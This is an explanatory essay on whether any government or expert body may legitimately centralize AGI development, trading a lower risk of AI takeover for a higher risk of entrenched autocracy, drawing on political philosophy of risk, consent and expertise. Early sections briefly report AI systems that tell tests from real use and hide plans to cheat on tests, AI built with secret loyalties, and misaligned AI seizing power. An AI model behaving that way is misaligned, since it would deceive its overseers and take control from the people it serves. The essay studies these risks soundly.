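# Legitimacy objections to imposing centralized AI control for the sake of safety

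## The proposed trade and the question of who may make it

Legitimacy objections to centralized AI control are arguments that no expert body or government has the right to place the development of the most powerful AI under a single authority, even if doing so would make a catastrophe less likely. People who propose centralizing control mainly for safety expect one cautious developer to be less likely than many competing ones to build AI that humans cannot control. But that developer could also become an autocracy, or serve one. The legitimacy objection is about who may trade one danger for the other on everyone else's behalf, which is a separate question from whether the trade is a good one.

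The plans concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do essentially all economically useful human work. A *centralized project* is a single project with sole control over developing the most advanced AI in a country, a bloc or the world. Central control has a range of supporters. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organization Forethought, tentatively favours a project run by a coalition of democracies and modelled on the satellite consortium Intelsat. In the article *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that a technology this dangerous cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. Nationalization could keep several projects separate or merge them into one.

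### AI takeover and entrenched autocracy

AI takeover is the loss of human control to AI systems whose aims differ from ours. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes loss of control in general as AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", whether people cede control passively or the systems actively undermine it. The usual argument for worrying about takeover starts from the difficulty of *alignment*, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) explains that power and resources help with almost any goal. If developers fail at alignment, a capable system with the wrong goals would therefore have reason to gather power and resources, and might disempower humanity along the way.

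Nobody can say with much confidence how likely this is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) cites models that can distinguish tests from real use and models that learn to hide their plans to cheat on tests, but it finds too little evidence to determine whether such traits would lead to a loss of control.

Entrenched autocracy is rule by one person or a small group that AI makes very hard to remove. Autocrats ordinarily depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, and AGI could do the work of all three. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes an extreme version. If AI began to accelerate its own progress, the first project to reach AGI might soon automate more than 99 percent of the economy, raise its own army, disarm other powers and stop anyone else from building a rival system. The note calls these possibilities speculative,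 but its argument does not require anyone to plan a coup. Somebody has to decide what the AGI is aligned to, and the obvious candidate is the project's governing board, which would then control the most powerful systems in the world by default.

Aligning an AGI does not remove this danger and may make it worse. An aligned AGI does what its controllers want, and *Misalignment or misuse?* concludes that a few humans who controlled one would have an unparalleled concentration of power, which plausibly no human can be trusted with.

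### Why a single project might reduce the risk of takeover

The main argument for a single project is that it would end the race between developers. Developers say they would like to move more slowly and spend more on safety, but each fears that the others would overtake it. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a unified project could balance speed and safety without fear of being overtaken. The paper also warns that the project could become very powerful compared with any single state that joined it.

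*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) formalizes the racing argument. In its model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed and raises the risk of doom given AGI. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Consolidation improves welfare in some versions of the model. The fixed pool is an important assumption, because a government that merged its AI companies would probably also give the merged project more money and computing power. In the model, extra resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, and they raise or lower the risk of doom depending on the size of the market.

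A second benefit is security. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained system, can run the system without taking its builder's precautions. A single project has fewer separate defences to maintain and can draw on a government's security services.

A centralized project would also have more room to pause. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a single project spend heavily on finding out how hard alignment is, track its progress against clear metrics, and halt development if it is not on course. A company with rivals a few months behind would find that hard. MacAskill thinks the ability to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

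### Hadshar and Davidson's analysis

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weighed these benefits against the costs in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note updated in March 2025. They asked whether the West, which in practice means mainly the United States, should have one AGI project or several, a narrower question than whether to centralize AI in general.

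They expect a single project to reduce racing among western developers, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can compete with each other, and regulation could restrain several projects without merging them. Competition also does some good, since rivals have reason to scrutinize each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. The effect on the race with China could go either way. Pooling western computing power might lengthen the American lead, leaving more time to slow down later. But China might centralize in response, try harder to steal model weights, or blockade Taiwan to hold the Americans back. A project that politicians had sold to the public as the way to beat China would also be harder to pause at the crucial moment. A single project would be harder to steal from, but it would also be a more valuable target.

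On power the analysis is less balanced. Hadshar and Davidson describe three ways in which a merger would concentrate it.

- With no competing western projects, fewer outsiders have both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. It becomes easier, for example, to build AI systems with a secret loyalty to one person or faction.
- Competing companies have to sell their best systems to keep up. A monopoly can keep its best systems to itself, and the rest of the world falls behind.
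- A single project would work more closely with the US government than any one of several would, so that two centres of power become something nearer to one.

Good design could lessen all of this. The project might let many companies adapt and resell its models, or accept limits on lobbying and on investment in the media. Hadshar and Davidson consider such safeguards weaker than competition because a government can reverse its policies, while a company that stops selling loses its market. They had seen no convincing plan for preventing a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power.

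They conclude that centralization is "probably net bad", but they are very unsure. They would change their minds if regulation proved unable to curb western racing, if only a single project could be made secure, or if China could not keep up. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many in the field do, and they had not modelled the trade between the two risks. Someone with a much higher estimate could accept nearly every step of their reasoning and still favour a single project. MacAskill, writing at the same organization about a year later, does favour one, but with a different design in which several democratic governments would check one another. He still lists concentration and abuse of power among its drawbacks compared with well-regulated private development.

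That comparison points to *gatekeeping regulation*, an alternative that is easy to confuse with centralization. Several developers remain, but the state can test, delay or block dangerous systems. Hadshar and Davidson give the example of a central body whose approval any developer would need before training a significantly more capable AI. Officials with that power could abuse it by favouring one company or blocking another out of spite. However, the worry about autocracy comes from sole control of an AGI, which these officials would not have.

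### The planner's example

A hypothetical case separates the arithmetic of the trade from the question of who may make it. A planner advises a government on whether to create a centralized project, using the probabilities below. The two outcomes are mutually exclusive, so the planner can add their probabilities.

| | AI takeover | Entrenched autocracy | Either catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without centralization | 20% | 5% | 25% |
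| With centralization | 10% | 12% | 22% |

Centralization lowers the total by 3 points, and the planner recommends it.

Adding the columns treats the two catastrophes as equally bad, which is a moral judgment. Let *T* stand for the badness of takeover and *A* for the badness of autocracy. The project lowers the probability of takeover by 10 percentage points and raises the probability of autocracy by 7, so it reduces expected harm only if 0.10*T* is greater than 0.07*A*, that is, if autocracy is less than about 1.43 times as bad as takeover. Someone who thinks that takeover would probably kill everyone, and that even a long tyranny might end, will accept the trade easily, while someone who thinks a permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction may refuse it.

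The recommendation is just as sensitive to the probabilities. If the planner had started from a takeover risk of 8 percent, in line with Hadshar and Davidson's estimate, and the project had halved it while the risk of autocracy still rose from 5 to 12 percent, the total risk would have risen from 13 to 16 percent.

Even if the planner's numbers are right and the two outcomes are equally bad, the population's risk of autocracy is now 7 percentage points higher than before because somebody decided that it should be.

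### Justification and legitimacy

The planner's calculation offers a *justification*, meaning good reasons for a policy, such as its expected results. *Legitimacy* is the right of a particular body to decide on the policy and enforce it. In *Justification and Legitimacy*, the political philosopher A. John Simmons (1999) argues that one can exist without the other. He was writing about states, and he defines a state's legitimacy as a moral right to be the only body that imposes binding duties on its subjects, to have them comply, and to coerce those who do not.

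He compares this to a business, which may be efficient, generous and useful, and treat its willing clients impeccably, without having any right to have you as a client. If a gardening company that does excellent work for your neighbours at a fair price mows your lawn unasked and leaves a bill, neither the quality of its work nor your neighbours' satisfaction obliges you to pay. Only something that had passed between you and the company, most obviously an agreement, could do that. Similarly, the planner's three points are a reason to want the project, but they do not show that the planner or the planner's government has *standing*, the entitlement to make a given decision for others. A body could acquire standing through *authorization*, an act by which the people affected, or their representatives, give it the right to decide.

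Simmons adds that a state's legitimacy can differ from person to person, so it may have legitimacy over people who consented but not over their neighbours. The same could be true of an AI project. He also distinguishes legitimacy from popular support, because otherwise a state could make itself legitimate by indoctrinating people. This concern applies fairly strongly to a project whose AI systems might be very good at persuasion.

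His view is a minority one among philosophers. Kant held that people's rights are secure only under a state, so everyone has a duty to enter one, and he did not require a history of dealings between a particular state and each of its subjects. John Rawls also gave justification and legitimacy similar grounds. Joseph Raz held that the main argument for any authority's legitimacy is that people who follow it are more likely to act successfully on the reasons that apply to them. By that standard, a planner with better estimates than the public has at least some claim to decide.

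The strict consent standard would also condemn ordinary taxation as well as the AI project, because hardly anyone chose the state they live in. The objection can rest on the weaker claim that a decision this grave and this hard to reverse requires authorization from the people it affects or from their representatives.

### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the objection runs as follows.

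1. Creating a centralized project trades one grave risk for another: it lowers the risk of AI takeover and raises the risk of entrenched autocracy.
2. People reasonably differ on whether to make that trade.
3. A good expected result does not by itself give a body the right to choose for them.
4. No one has given any body that right.
5. So imposing the trade is illegitimate.

Some people deny that there is a trade at all (premise 1). Hadshar and Davidson doubt that centralizing would cut takeover risk significantly, and if they are right, the plan fails regardless of any question about rights. An optimist about institutional design could also deny the premise by producing safeguards strong enough that centralizing would not raise the risk of autocracy.

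There is decent evidence that informed people differ (premise 2). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to name the three areas of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Power centralization drew 23.5 percent and dangerous capabilities 21.6 percent, and no risk reached 27 percent. The question covered five years and did not ask about a trade, so the result shows only that priorities are scattered. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of speakers' arguments about AI risk, found some who place the danger in human misuse and deny that AI has any agency. A defender of rule by experts would answer that better estimates can settle such disputes. They might settle how likely the two outcomes are, but they would not settle how much worse one is than the other.

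Two replies reject premise 3, that good results never confer a right to choose. The first appeals to *hypothetical consent*, the agreement people would give under specified conditions, whether or not they have given it. Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, start from Rawls's original position, an imagined choice in which people pick principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. They argue that people in this position would care so much about avoiding existential catastrophe that they would have reason to reject a guarantee of democracy. A supporter of centralization could add that reasons everyone would accept from that position confer the right to choose. The second reply appeals to emergency and makes the more limited claim that when disaster is close and there is no time to consult the public, whoever can prevent it may act until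 the danger has passed.

An elected government can reject premise 4, that no one has given it the right to make this trade, because its voters chose it to make hard decisions about their safety. At most, this answer covers its own citizens. *Excluded nations*, the states that would be affected by the project but have no vote in it, have not authorized it. A treaty or referendum could in principle make the premise false for many more people.

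Supporters of a single project can also accept all four premises and apply the same objection to private companies. Companies that race toward AGI expose the public to a risk of takeover, 20 percent in the planner's example, and nobody authorized them to do so either.

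## Risk imposed without consent

The complaints against the project and the companies both rest on the assumption that exposing people to a grave risk without their agreement wrongs them even if the disaster never happens. Suppose a government creates a centralized project, its leaders behave well, and the danger passes. Nobody has lost anything, so it is unclear whether anyone has grounds for complaint, and philosophers who write about rights have found it hard to say what those grounds would be.

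### Wronged but unharmed

The standard case is Russian roulette played on a sleeping man. Someone loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at the man's head and pulls the trigger. The gun does not fire and the man never finds out, so he suffers neither injury nor fear. The philosopher Martin Smith (2024) argues in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that this still looks like a violation of the man's rights. No amount of pleasure could justify the game, a bystander could have used force to stop it, and the state could legitimately punish the shooter afterwards.

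Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) discussed the same case in *The Realm of Rights* but did not reach that conclusion. She thinks people have a claim against others not to be harmed, but denies that a risk is itself a harm. Most people would rather be sure of getting a bruise than face a small chance of death, but that preference does not make the chance of death a harm.

She also found no satisfactory way to state a claim against risk. If every risk counts, a man who throws a log onto a highway infringes a claim of everyone who could conceivably have tripped over it, even someone in Hong Kong who might have changed plans and flown in that day. If only high risks count, someone has to decide how high, and which harm to measure the risk of, since a walker who trips might get a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck. The harm of entrenched autocracy is just as hard to measure, because it could be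 anything from stifling paternalism to mass murder. She concludes that roulette is wrong because it imposes a high risk and nothing in the circumstances makes that permissible, an explanation that doesn't depend on the victim having any claim.

The disagreement affects how much consent matters. Only the person who holds a claim can waive it, which is why a surgeon needs the patient's agreement as well as a good prognosis. If roulette is wrong only because the shooter has no good reason to impose the risk, a good enough reason might make a risk permissible without anyone's agreement. Thomson allows that there can be good reason to impose even a high risk on someone. The planner would say that cutting the total risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points is such a reason.

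The best argument that people have a real claim against being put at risk starts from the interests that rights protect. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) sets out an argument of this kind by Stephen Perry, who agrees with Thomson that risks are not harms. If a toxin makes a quarter of exposed workers ill, each worker either has the traits that will make him ill or does not, and the 25 percent is a fact about the group. But Perry argues that people's interest in not being harmed is weighty enough to give them a second interest, in the security of the first, and that rights can protect this second interest too.

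*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi driver who, annoyed by a bridge that has begun to lift, asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers decline, but the driver did at least ask, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few if any of the eight billion people whose lives Häggström thinks his products may put at risk. If the driver had jumped without asking and landed safely, the passengers would still have a serious complaint, because he staked something that was theirs. A government that risks permanently depriving its citizens of the ability to remove their rulers also stakes something that is theirs, even if the gamble pays off.

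### The paralysis problem

But if people have a right against every risk of harm, almost everything is forbidden. Driving to work puts each pedestrian on the route at some risk. Even making toast carries a chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. If everyone put at risk had to agree first, people could do almost nothing. Philosophers call this the *paralysis problem*.

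David McCarthy, whose view Smith discusses, holds that every imposed risk infringes a right but that good enough reasons can make the infringement permissible. For example, someone who suddenly falls ill may take another person's drug to save his own life when there is no time to ask. Smith objects that this makes rights too weak. People make toast, at some risk to their neighbours, just because they want some, and a right that gives way to such a minor reason offers little protection. Applying McCarthy's view to AI control raises a further problem, because somebody has to weigh the reasons against the right, and the dispute is about whether the planner is entitled to do that.

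Intentions do not separate the two cases either. McCarthy suggests that playing Russian roulette on a neighbour is worse than making toast because the shooter means to impose a risk, and Holm has defended a variant based on the shooter's reasons. Smith replies with the case of a man whose toaster is broken and who plays roulette on his neighbour because a third party has promised him toast for doing so. The man only wants the toast and has no wish to endanger anyone, but this hardly makes his act better. By the same reasoning, a planner's sincere regret about the risk of autocracy does little to justify imposing it, so any defence has to rest on the size of the benefit.

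### A threshold of acceptable risk

A more direct repair is to limit the right to high risks. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, considered a probability cutoff that falls as the harm gets worse, so that an act violates someone's rights when its expected harm to that person (the probability multiplied by the size of the harm) reaches a fixed value. He could not find a principled way to set that value. The natural-rights tradition he worked in treats even the theft of a penny as a violation. Since it sets no minimum size for certain harms, it has no obvious basis for setting one for possible harms. Nozick's larger aim was to show that a minimal state is compatible with natural rights. Jared Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that this attempt fails at every step, but the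 puzzle about risk does not depend on whether it succeeds.

Smith gives two counterexamples to any probability threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 500,000. A shooter who picks at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which has a bullet in one of its chambers, stays below it, but a bystander could still rightly stop him by force. Or suppose a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. Dumping it in a pond he shares with one neighbour would give her a 1 in 1,000 chance of harmful exposure. Dumping it in a river would give each of the million people downstream a 1 in a million chance. Under the threshold, using the river may violate nobody's right, although it will more likely than not harm someone.

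Neither counterexample helps the planner much, because both depend on the risk to each person being tiny. Entrenched autocracy would affect the whole population at once, so each person bears its full probability. In the planner's example that probability is 12 percent, or about one in eight. The project itself adds 7 of those points, about the risk of playing Russian roulette with a fourteen-chamber revolver, and nobody would set a threshold high enough to allow that.

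The planner can reply more convincingly that the threshold should apply to each person's total risk, which the project lowers from 25 to 22 percent. A surgeon could say the same about an operation that replaces one danger with a slightly smaller one, and would still need the patient's consent. But centralizing AI, unlike surgery, cannot be limited to the people who consent to it.

Smith's own solution is to propose that the risk of an outcome can also depend on how much special explanation the outcome would need. If the roulette victim dies, the death needs no special explanation, however many revolvers there were, because the bullet had to be somewhere. If making toast kills the neighbour, people will look for an explanation such as faulty wiring, a gas leak or a householder who slept through the fire. Smith thinks we have a right against harms that would be a fairly normal result of what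 someone does.

Smith does not discuss AI, but his test is useful for judging a centralized project. The test is whether it would need a special explanation if the project's board ended up ruling the country. In Forethought's scenario, where the board comes to control the most powerful systems by default, it would need very little. In a design closer to MacAskill's, with several democratic governments checking one another, several separate safeguards would have to fail first, and each failure would need explaining. A right of this kind would therefore rule out some projects and allow others, even at the same estimated probability of autocracy. Smith says little about why people should have such a right, beyond suggesting that agents are more fully responsible for the normal results of their actions. That makes it a weak foundation for policy, but it fits ordinary judgments about roulette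 and toast better than a probability alone does.

### The Faust parameter

Anyone who wants a numerical limit on acceptable risk has to decide who sets it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Should GPT exist?* (2023), treated it as a matter of personal judgment. He used the term *Faust parameter* for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept for the sake of continued AI development. According to Häggström, Aaronson put his own at 2 percent. He would not consider a lower risk reason enough to halt development, because so many other things threaten humanity and AI might save us from them.

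Häggström does not give his own figure for acceptable risk, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts well into double digits. He notes that even very small probabilities look bad when the whole species is at stake. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, an awful lot for a single product. He does not call such a risk forbidden on that basis alone, since decision theorists still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

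He also warns against applying the parameter to one AI model at a time. Anyone who accepts a 2 percent risk for GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released when he was writing, would presumably accept it for GPT-6 and GPT-7 as well, and for each new version of the rival systems. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving 35 releases is

0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49

so by then humanity is slightly more likely to be extinct than alive. To keep the total at 2 percent over the same 35 releases, each one could carry a risk of at most about 0.058 percent, or 1 in 1,700.

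It is doubtful that the risks of successive releases are independent. If the danger depends mainly on whether alignment is hard, surviving ten releases is some evidence that the eleventh is safe too, and the total risk grows more slowly than the formula predicts. But later systems are more capable, so the risk per release could rise.

The same arithmetic applies to a centralized project. Its leaders and the governments that supervise them will change, and each new group could abuse the project. Even a 1 percent chance of entrenched autocracy per year compounds to more than the planner's 12 percent by the thirteenth year and to almost 40 percent after fifty. A government could also centralize in small steps, such as merging computing resources one year and exempting the project from legislative oversight the next, with each step's risk below any reasonable threshold. Approving each step would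 not amount to approving the result.

A more basic problem is that a Faust parameter reflects the risk of extinction one person would accept, but everyone faces that risk. If the actual risk is 1 percent, and Aaronson would accept it but his neighbour would accept only 0.1 percent, one of them will have to live with the other's choice.

### Compensation when nobody can pay

The other repair is to permit risky acts and require the people who impose the risks to pay compensation. Nozick distinguished compensating only the people who are harmed from compensating everyone exposed, whether or not the harm occurs.

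Compensating the injured works fairly well for car accidents because courts and insurers still function afterward. After an AI takeover, there might be no one left to pay or to receive the money. Under an entrenched autocracy, many victims would be alive to sue, but the autocrat would control the courts. The people responsible for the project might be in power, in prison or dead. If a duty to compensate lapses whenever the harm occurs, it gives a government no reason to be careful.

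Nozick noticed a similar difficulty with risks of death and proposed a remedy. If a person's estate would be owed a payment for their death, they can benefit while alive by selling the right to that payment to a company that buys many such rights. The price cannot exceed the amount of the payment multiplied by its probability. A promise of $1 million in the event of an autocracy with a 12 percent probability would be worth at most $120,000. But the buyer would have to collect from the autocrat. If the chance of doing so is 1 in 100, the promise is worth at most $1,200, and a sensible company would probably not buy it.

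That leaves paying everyone in advance. Nozick considered this fairer than letting people endanger one another freely, but thought the cost of calculating and making all the payments would be enormous. A government could manage it more easily than private citizens, for instance through an equal dividend from the project's revenue. However, people who cannot refuse a payment have not agreed to the price, just as Simmons's gardening company would not acquire the right to mow your lawn by leaving cash instead of a bill.

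Nozick's own conditions also count against the planner. He wanted to allow compensation in place of prior agreement only where agreement is impossible or very expensive to get, and he excluded acts that cause general fear. A government certainly could not get every individual's agreement to centralized AI control. But if it spends a year designing the project, it could put the plan to a legislature or to the voters in that time, so it cannot claim that it had no way to ask.

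### Mutual risks

Drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking their permission or paying them, and most people still regard driving as fair. Charles Fried's explanation, which Nozick discusses, is that people would agree to a system in which everyone may impose normal risks of death on everyone else. Each person gains the freedom to pursue their own ends in return for granting others the same freedom, and the risks they bear are ones they would run for their own purposes. Whether hypothetical agreement can stand in for actual agreement is a large and separate question. Even if it cannot, the exchange has some force as a justification, because people who benefit from imposing risks can hardly complain when others do the same.

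Nozick thought the exchange was less fair than it looks. Children who die in accidents never got to impose comparable risks on anyone, and it does not help them that every adult was once a child. In a centralized project, nearly everyone is in the children's position. The project's leaders and the officials above them impose the risk of autocracy on ordinary citizens, who get no comparable power to impose risks in return. The leaders may even benefit if autocracy results.

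A supporter could drop the idea of an exchange and argue from the benefits alone. Everyone's risk of takeover falls from 20 to 10 percent, much as a flood barrier protects everyone behind it, including people who voted against it. This is the most persuasive reply in the group, and it would justify much ordinary safety regulation. But it requires everyone to gain, and people disagree about how bad takeover is compared with entrenched autocracy. Someone who considers autocracy twice as bad is worse off under the trade, even if every probability in the planner's example is correct.

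### Informed consent for a whole population

In medicine, such differences are usually handled by letting each patient decide. Häggström asks whether informed consent could also work for engineering projects that affect many third parties, and finds a dilemma in the work of Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk. If each affected person has a veto, every large project stops. Even if all but one in a million people in a country of 300 million approved of a centralized project, the remaining 300 could block it. If people have no veto, Hansson thinks it is wrong to speak of informed consent, because the arrangement "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

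A universal veto is also flawed because it favours the status quo when both action and inaction are dangerous. In the planner's example, one objector could keep everyone else at a 20 percent risk of takeover, which they would not have consented to either.

Medicine also differs from engineering in who decides its goals. Lotte Asveld (2006) observes that the medical profession supplies the knowledge used to define health, while engineers serve goals that they work out with clients and regulators who represent the public. A patient who consents to an operation usually agrees with the surgeon about what a good result would be. People asked to approve a centralized project might disagree about its purpose, and asking them only for a yes or no would give them no say over alternatives such as gatekeeping regulation.

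Häggström accepts the dilemma and concludes that the medical idea of informed consent does not suit decisions on this scale. The closest comparison he finds in the literature is geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate), which Wong has examined as a problem of consent. Like very advanced AI, geoengineering could have enormous effects on virtually everyone, and nobody could opt out.

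He still demands "democratically legitimate collective consent" before developers go ahead. He would do so even if catastrophe could be ruled out, because AI that works as intended would still upend the labour market and transform the rest of society. He wants elections in which campaigns centre on AI risk and voters are well informed about it. When he wrote in August 2025, he saw neither. He was criticizing AI companies, but the same criticism would apply to a government that centralized AI without such a vote.

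Hansson's point still applies to this demand. A citizen who votes against the project and loses has not consented to it, so "collective consent" is a slightly misleading name for what Häggström has in mind, and *authorization* is a better one. The demand replaces a right to refuse with a right to take part in the decision, a weaker right but one that everyone can have at once.

The arguments about individual rights support the same conclusion. Nozick observed that a society has to decide which dangerous activities are valuable enough to permit, allowing mining and trains but banning Russian roulette, and that in a state of nature no body is entitled to decide this for everyone. Thomson concluded that throwing a log onto the highway is wrong largely because dumping there is illegal. She thought it would not have been wrong if the town had given residents the legal right to dump debris on a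 little-used stretch of road, even if one man chose to walk there every day. He never agreed to the risk, but his town had a procedure for deciding such things. The planner's government would need at least that much authorization, and its project would also endanger people who have no vote under that government.

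## Why expert estimates may not be enough to justify coercion

The planner could answer that a government needs less authorization when its advisers understand a danger much better than the public does. Some proposals for controlling AI rely heavily on expert opinion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for a global halt partly by citing computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 20 percent estimate of the probability of catastrophe and a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. These estimates may be correct, but the planner would still need to show that they entitle anyone to coerce the people who doubt them.

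### Estlund on experts and bosses

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognizing them. He nevertheless asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls the inference from expertise to authority the *expert/boss fallacy*.

Estlund thinks government needs a justification that is acceptable from every *qualified* point of view. He does not require everyone's consent, and he thinks a refusal to consent can sometimes be void. Crazy and vicious views are disqualified, so a racist who wants to rule other races cannot block a policy by objecting to it. But a view can be false and still qualify. Estlund thinks that even if the pope knew God's will, that would not entitle Catholics to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

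Doubts about AI takeover seem clearly reasonable. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, considers it effectively zero. One of them must be badly wrong, but neither is crazy or vicious. A planner who sides with Yampolskiy therefore cannot expect every reasonable person to accept that the planner knows best.

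Estlund gives another reason for doubt in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a Cato Unbound debate with the economist Bryan Caplan. Educated people might share some trait that distorts their moral judgment. Caplan's research had controlled for race, class, gender and religion, but Estlund replied that there could be other distorting traits nobody has thought to control for. Citizens can reasonably worry about such a trait even if they can't name it.

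In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Caplan answered that "because I know best", if true, is a much better reason to be in charge than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. But Estlund does not defend democracy by appealing to numbers. Tossing a coin would also give everyone equal influence on the result, since no one would have any, but nobody wants to be governed that way. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds the jailer even if it is wrong, partly because trials are fairly good at finding the truth.

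On this model the planner is like an expert witness, whose evidence may decide the case but who does not pass sentence. Only the procedure, not each law it produces, has to be acceptable from all qualified points of view, so a few sceptics cannot veto every safety law. LeCun would have a much stronger complaint against a project imposed on the planner's word than against the same project approved through a properly conducted public debate and vote.

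### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz's account is more favorable to the planner because it bases an authority's legitimacy on helping people act on the reasons that apply to them, which does not normally require their agreement. An AI developer already has strong reasons not to release a system that could kill people. If a safety agency is better than the developer at spotting such systems, the developer will act on those reasons more reliably by obeying the agency.

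Raz makes an exception for decisions that are more important for people to make themselves than to make correctly. Choosing a spouse is an obvious example, and choosing between a risk of takeover and a risk of autocracy may be another.

Critics think Raz's account gives experts too much authority. Fabienne Peter's *Political Authority and Expertise* discusses Stephen Darwall's objection that Raz doesn't distinguish clearly enough between expertise and legitimate authority. For example, an investor who ignores an excellent financial adviser may lose money, but she hasn't disobeyed anyone. Peter herself doubts that anyone has sufficiently robust expertise on many of the complex issues that political decisions involve.

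*Authority and Expertise* proposes a stricter condition, which is that an expert's authority can make up for people's unreliable judgment only if obeying the expert does not expose them to very similar problems. This condition is hard for a centralized project to meet, because citizens who cannot tell whether an AI system is safe will also struggle to tell whether the people running the project are competent, or whether they have started to use it for their own benefit. An agency that tests companies' systems is more likely to meet the condition, because its task is narrower and the companies can contest its findings.

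### Narayanan and Kapoor on takeover probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, doubt that anybody has the relevant expertise. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* starts from a principle close to Estlund's, that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who act on a forecast therefore have to explain it to the public, which they can do only if the forecaster has explained it to them.

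A forecaster might try to estimate the risk of AI takeover from past cases. Insurers predict car accidents from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a *reference class*. AI takeover has no such class. People have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but we can't learn much from either about whether humans could lose control of a superintelligent machine.

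A well-tested theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often large ones occur. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government.

That leaves the forecaster's track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an excellent one would prove little. They imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability of an event. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, and so greatly exaggerates very rare dangers. If the two forecast different sets of events, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better one scored higher, even under the more sensitive of two common scoring rules. Their forecasts differ only on the rarest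 1 percent of events, and the better forecaster's small advantage there is hidden by chance variation in the scores on all the others.

The test is much easier if both forecasters answer the same questions, because luck then affects them equally. Roughly 1,000 questions about events with less than a 1 in 100 chance of happening would be enough. But no forecaster has a record like that on anything resembling AI takeover.

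Scoring rules may also bias the estimates. A common rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect uncertain forecasters to err on the high side. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) quotes the opposite worry, that people on the forecasting site Metaculus can safely predict human survival because points will not matter if everyone is dead. In March 2026 the average forecast there was a 5 percent chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 of the 5 percentage points.

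Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasts of technical milestones, because people can check them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. The typical forecast in each group was between 3 and 4 hours. These forecasts can be checked in weeks, but even if they prove accurate, that would not show that the same people can predict a takeover.

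### Uncertainty about the alternatives

The essay goes on to reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader replied in the comments that if nobody can estimate the danger, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor also choose a reference class in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) when they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control.

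The best answer from critics of a centralized project is that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom, so only they have to justify their numbers. This is a reasonable rule for coercion, and it helps the critics, who have no reference class for their own fears of AI-enabled autocracy. To recommend the project, the planner has to forecast two dangers, each with and without it, and all four forecasts are open to the same criticism. But a burden of proof only determines who has to make the case, and doesn't ensure that things will go well if they fail to make it.

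Other writers object to waiting for better evidence. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the idea that policymakers can set some risks aside as speculative. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments need years to build the capacity to govern transformative AI, so they cannot wait until it exists to start. Their proposal is compatible with most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say, since a government can hire experts and learn to test AI systems without taking control of anyone's research.

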